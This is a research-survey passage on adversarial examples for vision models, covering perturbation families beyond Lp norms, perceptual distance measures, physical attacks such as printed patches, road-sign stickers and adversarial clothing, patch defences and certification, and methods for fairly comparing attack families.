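Rotating a photograph by a few degrees barely alters how it looks but changes almost every pixel value. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, 2018) measured two CIFAR-10 images that others had slightly rotated and shifted. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 length of the change was at least 15.8, more than thirty times the usual budget. An L2 budget large enough to include such images would also include almost any other image, so researchers describe these changes with other parameters.

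| Family | Constraint | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | One turn and one shift for the whole image | Largest angle, largest shift in pixels |
| Smooth warping | Pixels may move, but neighbours must move alike | Largest unevenness of the movement |
| Wasserstein | Brightness may move between pixels | Amount moved times distance |
| Colour change | One rule recolours the whole image | Largest change to any colour |
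| JPEG | The attacker changes the numbers that JPEG compression stores | Norm budget on those numbers |
| Weather | The attacker adds simulated fog or snow | Density |
| Patch | Any change inside one region, none outside | Size of the region |
| Semantic or generated | A generative model alters a feature such as hair colour, or makes a new image | Distance moved in the model's internal code |
| Unrestricted | People still see the true class | None |
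| Combination | Several of these changes in a row | A budget for each, and the order |

A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, which are the angle, the horizontal distance and the vertical distance. If an attacker can rotate an image by whole degrees up to 15 either way and shift it by whole pixels up to 3 in each direction, there are 31 × 7 × 7 = 1,519 possible versions. The attacker can try them all without computing a gradient.

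Warping gives each pixel i its own movement (uᵢ, vᵢ). A common way to measure unevenness adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j,

√((uᵢ − uⱼ)² + (vᵢ − vⱼ)²).

This sum is zero if all the pixels move the same distance in the same direction, so a limit on unevenness alone allows the whole image to shift any distance. These families therefore overlap, as the norms do.

Colour attacks replace every colour c in the image with a new colour g(c) and limit the distance between c and g(c). If g changes no value by more than 8/255, the result is also an L-infinity perturbation, but colour attacks usually make larger changes. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes two colour attacks and criticises both for producing unrealistic images that people easily notice. One shifts the hue and saturation of the image, and the other, ColorFool, keeps certain kinds of object within a range of natural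 colours.

A patch attack computes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · z,

where m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and z can be anything. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 75 values and can have an L2 length of up to 8.7. An L0 budget of 25 pixels would permit it, but would also permit 25 scattered dots, which look quite different. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, in *The Attack Generator*, put patches on another axis altogether. In their taxonomy, a limit to one area is part of the attacker's capabilities, while norms and rotations belong to the attacker's goals, as ways of staying unnoticed.

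Unrestricted examples have no numerical limit on the change to the input, and they needn't start from an existing image. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines them as images that people put in one class and the classifier puts in another. Deciding whether an image belongs to this family takes human judgement, so this family is the hardest to use in an automatic test.

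Attackers can also combine families, for instance by recolouring an image, rotating it and then adding an L-infinity perturbation. Dai and colleagues formalise this as a search for the most damaging sequence. The resulting image can be one that none of the combined families allows on its own. For example, changing one value by 0.5 fits the usual L1 and L2 budgets, and changing all values by 8/255 fits the L-infinity budget, but an image with both changes fits none of the three.

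### Norms as a test standard

Anyone can check a norm limit in a line of code, and two laboratories using L-infinity at 8/255 are testing the same thing. RobustBench, whose leaderboards cover more than 120 models, started with L-infinity and L2 because researchers had studied them most. Its maintainers also defend the norms for their uses outside security, such as making models easier to interpret or adapt to new tasks.

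Norms also make it possible to prove that no perturbation within a given budget can change a label. In the four-pixel model, an L-infinity perturbation of size ε lowers the score of 0.40 by at most 6ε, so no perturbation smaller than 0.40 / 6 ≈ 0.067 can change the label, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Croce and Hein extended this kind of guarantee to the many neural networks that are linear within small regions around each image. On CIFAR-10 they proved that a small network would label about 35% of images correctly under any perturbation in the L1, L2 or L-infinity set. However, their budgets were a quarter to a sixth of the usual ones, and the network's accuracy on unperturbed images was only 53%.

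A proof of robustness needs a precisely defined set of allowed changes, but that set doesn't have to be a norm ball. Dai and colleagues also list certified defences against patches and geometric changes. Norms have an advantage here mostly because researchers have worked on them for longer.

The choice among norms is less well justified. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), L-infinity came into use because digital sensors round off very small changes to each value. The paper calls this reasonable but arbitrary, since people also notice how many pixels have changed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a better reason. Testing a model on altered images requires their true labels, which are obtained by assuming that an image close to a 7 is still a 7. In his examples from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten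 digits, a 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2, while changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 moves it 8.4 from the original, even though people can still read it. L-infinity ranks these distances correctly, with the 7 and the 9 at 0.996 apart and the noisy digit only 0.3 from its original. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

### Norms and what people notice

Researchers often use the norm of a change to estimate whether people can see it. This works when the budget is very small. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which nobody can see. The rotated images show that two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large. Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm ensures that two images look alike, by asking 399 people to label images. Some participants saw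 unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and some saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well.

| Change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels, digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures show the share of answers that were correct. In the L0 study, a researcher edited the digits by hand, and people then almost always read them as something else. This is a problem for training as well as measurement, because a model trained to keep the old label on such an image would learn the wrong label.

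The L0 budget was in line with earlier attacks, but the L2 budget of 6 was twelve times the 0.5 now usual on CIFAR-10, and the L-infinity budget of 0.1 was about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. The study is therefore weak evidence against the assumption that changes within the usual budgets preserve the label. Participants also reported what they saw in the image, so the results don't show how often they would notice that someone had altered it.

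Laidlaw and colleagues proposed replacing norms with a learned measure called LPIPS. It feeds both images through a neural network, collects and rescales the activations at every layer into a list φ, and takes the L2 distance between the two lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The attacker may use any image x′ whose distance from the original image x, written d(x, x′), is at most ε. In a study with online workers, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of perturbation, including L2, L-infinity, warping and recolouring. The proposal therefore combines several families into one. It excludes patches because people can see them.

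LPIPS is also a neural network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with pairs of images that similarity measures and people rank the same way by closeness to a reference. Imperceptible changes often reverse the measures' ranking but not people's. *R-LPIPS* (2023) makes the same criticism and proposes a hardened version. An attacker who searches within an LPIPS limit may therefore end up exploiting errors in the measure. The limit also depends on which network computes the distance, whereas L2 distance doesn't depend on a network.

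Older formulas for image similarity don't use a neural network but have other faults. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave only 0.36 to a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy, but 0.89 to pictures of two different animals. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses people's judgements to guide each step of the search. It needs only a few rounds per image, but is still far too slow for a test on 10,000 images.

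### Norms and what attackers need

Even a perfect measure of how visible a change is would help only if attackers had to keep their changes invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that attackers seldom have to. They sort attackers by the inputs each may submit and look for a real case of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
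|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can see | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Pirates streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary | Banned visitors passing face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input with the required content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

People who illegally stream boxing matches can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it. More than fifty defence papers nevertheless used what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and must keep the change to it within a limit measured by a norm. The most common example in these papers was a subtly altered stop sign, although an attacker could cover the sign with a bag instead. An attacker under the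 standard rules could also submit the input unaltered and succeed if the model misclassifies it, which is more likely when a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissented on the last point. He argued that for security, the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. FGSM picks one point near each image, a tiny share of all possible inputs, but on most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error. He also defended small-norm research as basic science. According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant norm-limited examples as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions relied on training directly on the chosen norm, and they didn't seem to carry over.

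The criticism that norms model attackers poorly has held up well. The cropped, masked and blurred phishing pages fit the "any change that keeps its content" row much better than a norm budget. Norms are still useful in tests because a comparison between families needs sets that everyone can reproduce, but a result for three norms covers only a small part of what an attacker might do. For example, nothing at the online marketplace enforces the knife seller's limit of 0.03 per pixel. Buyers only have to recognise a knife, so the seller can crop the photograph, change the background or photograph a different knife.

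## Physical and digital attacks

The knife seller could edit the photograph before uploading it, or put a printed sticker on the knife before photographing it. The edit is a digital attack, because it alters the data given to the model. The sticker is a physical attack, because it alters an object or scene that a camera or other sensor then records. The model receives an image file either way, and the file may not show which method the seller used.

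Digital attackers need a way to get their own data into the model. The seller has one because the marketplace accepts uploads, but someone who wants to fool a passing car usually doesn't. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) calls such access difficult to get in the real world, though the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack that intercepts a camera's data before the operating system processes it.

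Some physical attacks work without touching the object. The survey lists attacks that project textures or laser patterns onto traffic signs, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera.

### Printing and photographing

A physical attacker chooses the colours of a surface, but not the pixel values that reach the model. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties a physical attack faces. Printers reproduce some colours badly and others not at all. Distance and angle change as a car approaches a sign, and the light may change too. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, and a camera may not register very small changes. Camera noise and image compression alter the picture further.

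Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first test of whether small perturbations survive being printed and photographed, using attacks that were not designed to survive either step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone. Software then used QR codes on each page to straighten and crop the pictures.

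They compared three white-box attacks with the same L-infinity budgets. One was the one-step FGSM. The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without the random start. The least-likely-class method also takes many small steps, but aims for the label that the model considers least probable. For each attack they measured

destruction rate = (adversarial examples that the model labels correctly after photographing) / (adversarial examples before photographing).

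Here are the results for a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the order of the attacks, so the one that did the most damage to files did the least, while FGSM stayed almost as effective. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. The samples are small, but the three attacks' destruction rates ranked in the same order at all four perturbation budgets they tried.

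When the researchers kept only digital images that the model got wrong with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and 87.5% for the least-likely-class method, but fell to 5.1% for FGSM. They also tried simulated distortions one at a time. Changing the brightness or contrast had little effect, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative examples.

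Small perturbations can survive printing and photographing much better if the attack accounts for those steps. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with attacks that compute the loss from the model's predictions on printed and photographed images. With budgets of 2 to 16, these attacks often reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero, but they did poorly on the original digital files. The experiment used only six images, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

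### Expectation over transformation

The four-pixel classifier, with weights 2, −1, 1 and −2, shows why a physical attacker has to account for the camera. In a digital file, changing the pixels by −0.10, +0.10, −0.10 and +0.10 was enough to flip the label. If the same pattern is a transparent sticker and the camera sees it one pixel too far to the right, pixel 1 keeps its original value and the last change falls outside the picture. The score then rises by 0.40 instead of falling.

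An attacker who doesn't know which position the camera will see can use −0.21, −0.21, +0.21 and +0.21, which gives a score of −0.02 in both positions. No pattern with changes of 0.20 or less works in both, whereas on a file anything above 0.067 is enough. One pixel of uncertainty therefore triples the necessary change. It also makes the pattern coarser, with two darkened pixels next to two lightened ones.

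Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that will

maximise E[log P(y\* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original image and y\* is the label the attacker wants. The function t is one transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, drawn at random from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability the model gives to y\* after that transformation, and E is the average over transformations drawn from T. The function d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

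The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so each step of the search draws a few transformations, computes the gradient through them and adjusts x′. For a solid object, x′ is the colour pattern on its surface and t draws the object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues tested the method on images, on simulated objects and on two objects from a 3D printer:

| Test | Given the attacker's label |
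|---|---|
| 1,000 images, 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated objects, 100 random views each | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% ("rifle") |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% ("espresso") |

The model recognised the turtle in 2% of the photographs and the baseball in 10%. Two objects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they showed that changes in viewpoint are not enough to protect real systems. EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work outside the chosen distribution of transformations, and widening that distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls EOT the standard way to make physical attacks.

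Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant that also averages over images and positions. If A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted at location l after transformation t, the attacker will

maximise E[log P(y\* | A(p, x, l, t))] over p.

The resulting patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. In the best-known demonstration, a model labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, the model's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. But Brown and colleagues measured success rates only on patches pasted into image files, using 400 images for each patch size. The printed patch also worked against a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled much of the picture.

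### Road signs and real cars

Eykholt and colleagues attacked stop signs with black and white stickers. Their method, RP2, averages over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because simulations can miss physical effects. It uses a mask to keep the perturbation on the sign and penalises colours that a printer can't produce.

One sticker design caused a classifier that distinguished 17 kinds of US road sign to label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of stationary tests and in 84.8% of frames from a moving car. The stationary tests covered fifteen combinations of distance and angle. A second design, made to look like graffiti, worked in ten of the fifteen, and four of its five failures were at the closest distance, five feet.

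The researchers had also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the first design's success rate fell to about 70%. Before a car can read a sign, it has to find it using an object detector, a model that locates and labels objects in a scene. (Object detectors are unrelated to detectors of adversarial examples.) *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a reply to an early version of the work. Eykholt and colleagues later reported an improved method that did fool an object detector.

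Products are harder to study because manufacturers keep their models secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The broadest test since then is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), by Wang, Xie and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent cars and tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and speed limit signs. They used two publicly available models to prepare signs for three published attacks, then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph.

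Only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model worked. Both worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. In the original papers, attacks transferred between academic models 51.6% of the time on average. The rates reported for individual attacks didn't predict which ones would work on the cars. RP2, reported at 18.9%, produced one of the two successes, while an attack reported at 89.8% failed on every car.

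Part of the explanation is that most of the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one success. Even if the attack works only 10% of the time at each of the ten moments, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

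These figures are only illustrative because real frames aren't independent, but the effect is large in practice. The success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50% to 90% by the older measures to 6.6% or less once Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Research in 2026 has moved further towards testing whole systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle reacts to its sensor input. It cites attacks that made an object detector miss more than 70% of its targets without affecting the complete driving system. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes attacks that used patches on a phone screen to change the steering of a physical driving platform. In one setting, a "left" patch produced an average steering angle of −20.5°, a "right" patch produced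 +13.1°, and a "straight" patch brought the angle close to zero.

### From file to full system

The word "physical" covers very different tests. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a "physical patch" evaluation of driving software that uses recorded drives. A scale with four steps describes such tests better than a simple division into physical and digital:

| Step | What the test includes | Example | What it leaves out |
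|---|---|---|---|
| File | Pixel values that the attacker sets exactly | FGSM on an uploaded photograph | All physical effects |
| Simulation | Computed changes of position, angle or light | Brown's pasted patches | Real printing and cameras |
| Object | A real object, a camera and one model | The turtle, Eykholt's road signs | Memory, tracking and control |
| Full system | A complete product | Wang's four cars | Conditions nobody tried, such as high speed |

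The scale from digital to physical attacks is separate from the attacker's knowledge and the type of perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues printed L-infinity perturbations, which most researchers apply only to files. Patches exist at every step of the scale. *PatchCleanser* (2021) contrasts Brown's printable patch with LaVAN, a purely digital patch attack from about the same time. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a public test set, consists of patches that can be rotated, resized and pasted into image files. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to their model, while Wang and colleagues knew nothing about the internals of the cars' systems.

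### The same defence on both sides

Researchers often assume that a defence that withstands digital attacks will also withstand physical ones. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) gives the usual reason, that attacks weaken when carried out physically. Two studies of object detectors can be used to check this assumption, because each tested the same defences against both digital and physical attacks.

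Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, designed shirts and trousers that hide the wearer from an object detector. They tested nine defences on computer renderings of the clothes, then filmed two people turning around in real versions. For the renderings, they report average precision (AP), which measures how well the detector finds people, so higher is better for the defender. For the real clothes, they report the share of frames in which the detector missed the person, so lower is better.

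One set of clothes targeted the undefended object detector. Another targeted three versions at once, two of them defended.

| Defence | One target: rendered, AP | One target: worn, missed | Three targets: rendered, AP | Three targets: worn, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 96.1% | 0.2% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 62.7% | 5.5% | 11.1% | 64.8% |
| FNC | 7.6% | 95.3% | 3.7% | 98.4% |
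| Jedi | 5.3% | 78.9% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| IDBD | 1.7% | 25.0% | 0.8% | 69.5% |
| LGS | 0.9% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| NAPGuard | 0.0% | 96.1% | 0.6% | 96.1% |

LGS, which smooths areas where pixel values change sharply, looks useless on the renderings of the first set, but on the real clothes it cut the share of missed frames from 96% to 28%. Jedi, which finds areas with unusually complex pixel patterns and fills them in, was the best of the nine defences on renderings of the second set but only fifth on the real clothes. Zhang and colleagues attribute its digital success to unrealistic rendering. For the second set, the rank correlation between the nine defences' results on renderings and on real clothes is only about 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order.

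Some of that disagreement may come from the measures. AP covers all confidence levels, while the other figure counts only people detected with more than 50% confidence. Many of the AP values are also so close to zero that their order means little. Still, Jedi's result is a reason not to treat a digital test as a safe lower bound on physical performance.

Adversarial training was the best defense overall, even though it used only small L-infinity perturbations and no adversarial clothes. But it failed against clothes designed to defeat it, one set of which hid the wearer from the detector in 76.6% of frames.

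Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found closer agreement between digital and physical results. Defences that did well on patches pasted into images generally also did well on 540 photographs of printed patches. The exception was PAD, which had an AP of 76.1% on pasted patches, close to the best result, but fell behind many others on printed ones. It tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them.

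### Finding patches and certifying against them

Most of these defences contain a detector that marks the part of the image it classifies as a patch. Its success depends heavily on what the patch looks like. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between the marked area and the real patch, as a share of the total area covered by either. For NAPGuard, a model trained to find patches, the overlap was 77.2% on patches from the T-SEA attack but only 10.6% on the more natural-looking patches from GNAP.

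On every set of real clothes that Zhang and colleagues tested, exactly as many attacks succeeded against either of the patch detectors NAPGuard and SAC as against no defence. Yet NAPGuard dealt well with printed patches in the study by Zheng and colleagues. For NAPGuard, whether the attack is a patch or a patterned shirt seems to matter more than whether it is physical or digital.

More varied training data helps. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a larger collection of patches, its AP on a type outside that collection rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Finding the patch precisely isn't always necessary. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but a defence called NutNet, which was only average at this, stopped more attacks.

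Certified defences come with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the result. *PatchCleanser* covers part of the image with a mask, classifies the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other places, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the labels differ, it adds a second mask to decide which one to use. The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, and for 62.1% of images the correct label was guaranteed against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

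For object detectors, certified guarantees come with lower ordinary performance. Zheng and colleagues tested defences for the YOLOv3 object detector against a single pasted T-SEA patch. They measured an AP of 68.5% for DetectorGuard and 69.2% for ObjectSeeker, which are both certified. NAPGuard and NutNet reached 87.4%, but they have no proven guarantee, and adaptive attacks can get past many uncertified defences.

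In principle, a certificate also covers a printed patch, because it holds for any pixel values inside the patch. But it holds only up to a set patch size in the image, and a printed patch can exceed that size if it is large or close to the camera. A sticker that fills 2% of the picture at ten metres fills about 8% at five metres, and adversarial clothes can cover most of a person. No study seems to have tested a certified defence on the same patches both pasted digitally into images and printed.

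Researchers have also tested detectors of small perturbations almost entirely on digital files. The results may not hold for photographs of printed images, because printing and photographing change clean images too. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, this process lowered the model's accuracy on one set of unaltered images from 85.3% to 79.8%. A detector with a threshold set on clean files could therefore raise false alarms on clean photographs, and printing might also remove the fine patterns the detector relies on.

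## How to test whether the family matters

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the images altered by one family of attacks and only 60% of those altered by another. The family may be the reason. But the second family's attacks may also have made smaller changes or run on faulty code, or the researchers may have saved the two sets of images in different file formats. A fair test changes the family and keeps everything else as equal as possible:

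1. Choose one task (naming the attack, detecting it, or labelling the image correctly) and one property that defines the families, such as the norm.
2. Pick several attack algorithms for each family. If PGD is the only L-infinity attack, a result about L-infinity may really be a result about PGD.
3. Decide how to make the families' budgets comparable.
4. Run every attack on the same original images. For detection and attack identification, keep only the altered images that fool the model.
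5. Split the data by original image, so that all versions of a photograph go into the training set or all go into the test set.
6. Report each family's score separately, then the average and the worst case.
7. Repeat the test with one whole family at a time left out of training.

### Making budgets comparable

An L2 length of 0.5 and an L-infinity size of 8/255 are in different units, so researchers need a common scale. They can match families by how often the attacks succeed, by a computed perceptual distance, or by how often people notice the change.

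Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, matched attacks by strength. They had found that a single budget can mislead. A network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist a warping attack called Elastic when the distortions were small, but larger distortions showed that its robustness didn't carry over. They therefore test each attack at six sizes. To choose the sizes, they train networks against the attack itself and record the best accuracy that any of them reaches at each size. They then pick the six sizes at which these accuracies come closest to the ones for L-infinity attacks. A model's score against the attack is

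100 × (sum of its accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies at those sizes).

A score of 100 means that the model does as well as networks trained against that very attack.

An easier version is to adjust each attack's budget until it fools a reference model on, say, 80% of images. The reference model has to differ from the model under test, because otherwise every family would have the same robust accuracy by construction.

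Matching attacks by success rate doesn't control for how the images look. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated images from six attacks without a norm limit, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). A recolouring attack called NCF fooled the target network on 92% of images but got the lowest average rating, −1.69. AdvPP, which uses an image generator, got the highest average rating, −0.52, but fooled the network on only 8%.

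Perceptual distance is much easier to compute than human ratings are to collect, but the evidence for it is mixed. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often people noticed the changes. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 other ways of comparing an altered image with its original, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first compares averages for whole attacks and the second compares individual images. A perceptual distance may therefore match two families on average but be a poor guide to any one image. Some automatic measures fail even on averages. A combined ranking from eight of them put the NCF attack first, although people found its images the most obviously altered.

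Asking people directly avoids this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. Participants said whether the two images were the same or different. For each attack, the researchers chose a small, a medium and a large budget, and people noticed changes of a given size about equally often across attacks. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a baseline for guessing and inattention.

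Attacks with the same numerical budget can differ a good deal in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks with a budget of 16. People picked out 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Only ten people took part, and each had to choose 20 of 40 images, all altered. The percentages therefore show which attacks were more visible, but not how often people would notice them in normal use.

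Human studies cost Fazlija and colleagues about £215 per attack. Failing to find a difference between two sets of ratings doesn't show that the sets are equal, so Fazlija and colleagues call altered and real images equivalent only if a statistical test shows that their average ratings are within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks passed. Researchers who say two families are equally visible should use a similar test.

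The best scale depends on the attacker. Visibility is a sensible scale if the attacker has to get past a human, but it matters little to someone illegally streaming a boxing match. A difference between families is more convincing if it appears on more than one scale.

Decision-based attacks such as the Boundary Attack start with a large change to the input and shrink it step by step, so researchers can't fix the size of the change in advance, as *BlackboxBench* (2023) points out. They can instead give such an attack a fixed number of queries and count it as a failure if the final change is still too large.

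### Choosing and splitting the images

A detector may do badly on a family because many of the family's attacks failed, leaving images that the model still labels correctly. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) therefore counts only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The first condition excludes images that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

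But filtering can leave the families with different photographs, because a weak attack succeeds mainly on images that are easy to attack. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that an attack's success depends heavily on the image it starts from. The remedy is to compare families only on originals that every attack succeeded on, as Shirian and colleagues did in some of their comparisons of L1 attacks. This can discard a lot of data. If three attacks succeed on 90, 80 and 50 of 100 images, all three succeed on between 20 and 50 of them, and those images are probably easier to attack than average.

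For robust accuracy, researchers should keep the failed attacks but still use the same originals for every family.

Splitting the data by original image prevents a different error. If the clean version of a photograph is in the training set and its PGD version is in the test set, the detector may partly be recognising the photograph. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping each input in only one part of the data.

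### Faulty code and file formats

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) warned that a good robustness result may only mean that the attack code is weak. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scoring each by how close its perturbations came to the smallest ones that any attack had found.

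On CIFAR-10, the original code for the L1 version of APGD, a variant of PGD, scored 90.9%, while the implementation in ART, a popular library, scored 26%. ART restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the allowance of 2,000 passes through the model before the attack could try smaller budgets. Researchers who used ART's implementation could easily conclude that L1 attacks are weak.

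An attack's original code isn't always the best version to use. For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The two use different loss functions by default. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports the same flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, so agreement between libraries doesn't prove that their code is correct.

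A safer approach is to run at least two implementations of each attack, give them the same number of passes through the model, and keep the better result for each image. Researchers can also test an implementation by removing the limit on how much it can change an image. The attack should then nearly always succeed, so a low success rate suggests a fault. One implementation in *AttackBench* succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images without that limit.

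File formats can mislead in a similar way. The clearest evidence comes from research on detecting AI-generated images. In GenImage, a common dataset, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage learned to use traces of compression and differences in image size. Removing these differences considerably changed how well the detectors worked across image generators.

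*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a subtler effect on the same dataset. One detector appeared to improve on heavily compressed images because the real images were already JPEG-compressed, so the added compression initially affected them less. Correcting for format changed this trend but not the ranking of the generators, which shows that a format difference can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another.

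Adversarial examples carry the same risk if the clean photographs are JPEG files and the attack code writes PNG files. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes two remedies, storing both classes uncompressed or compressing the uncompressed class as well. The first is usually better for adversarial examples, because compression can destroy the perturbation. Researchers should resize, round and save clean and altered images in the same way, then check that the saved altered images still fool the model.

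### Averages and worst cases

In an invented example, researchers alter the same 100 photographs with three families of attack, and all 300 altered images fool the model. They run a detector with one threshold for all three families, since an operator wouldn't know which family to expect.

| Family | Caught | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 2.2 points |
| B | 90 of 100 | 3.0 points |
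| C | 60 of 100 | 4.9 points |

The average is (95 + 90 + 60) / 3 ≈ 81.7%. For the worst-case score, a photograph counts only if the detector catches all three of its altered versions, the rule Granese and colleagues use. The three family scores don't determine this number. The detector missed 5 images in A, 10 in B and 40 in C. If all 55 misses involve different photographs, it caught all three versions of 45 photographs. If the misses in A and B all involve photographs that it also missed in C, it caught all three versions of 60. If misses are independent, the expected share is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 51.3%. Anyone who has the individual results can count the exact number.

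The standard error of each score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share caught and n is the number of images. The results for B and C come from the same photographs, so the standard error of their difference depends on how much the misses overlap. It would be √(3.0² + 4.9²) ≈ 5.7 points if the results were independent, and it lies between 4.6 and 6.4 points whatever the overlap. Even at 6.4, the gap of 30 points is far too large to be sampling noise.

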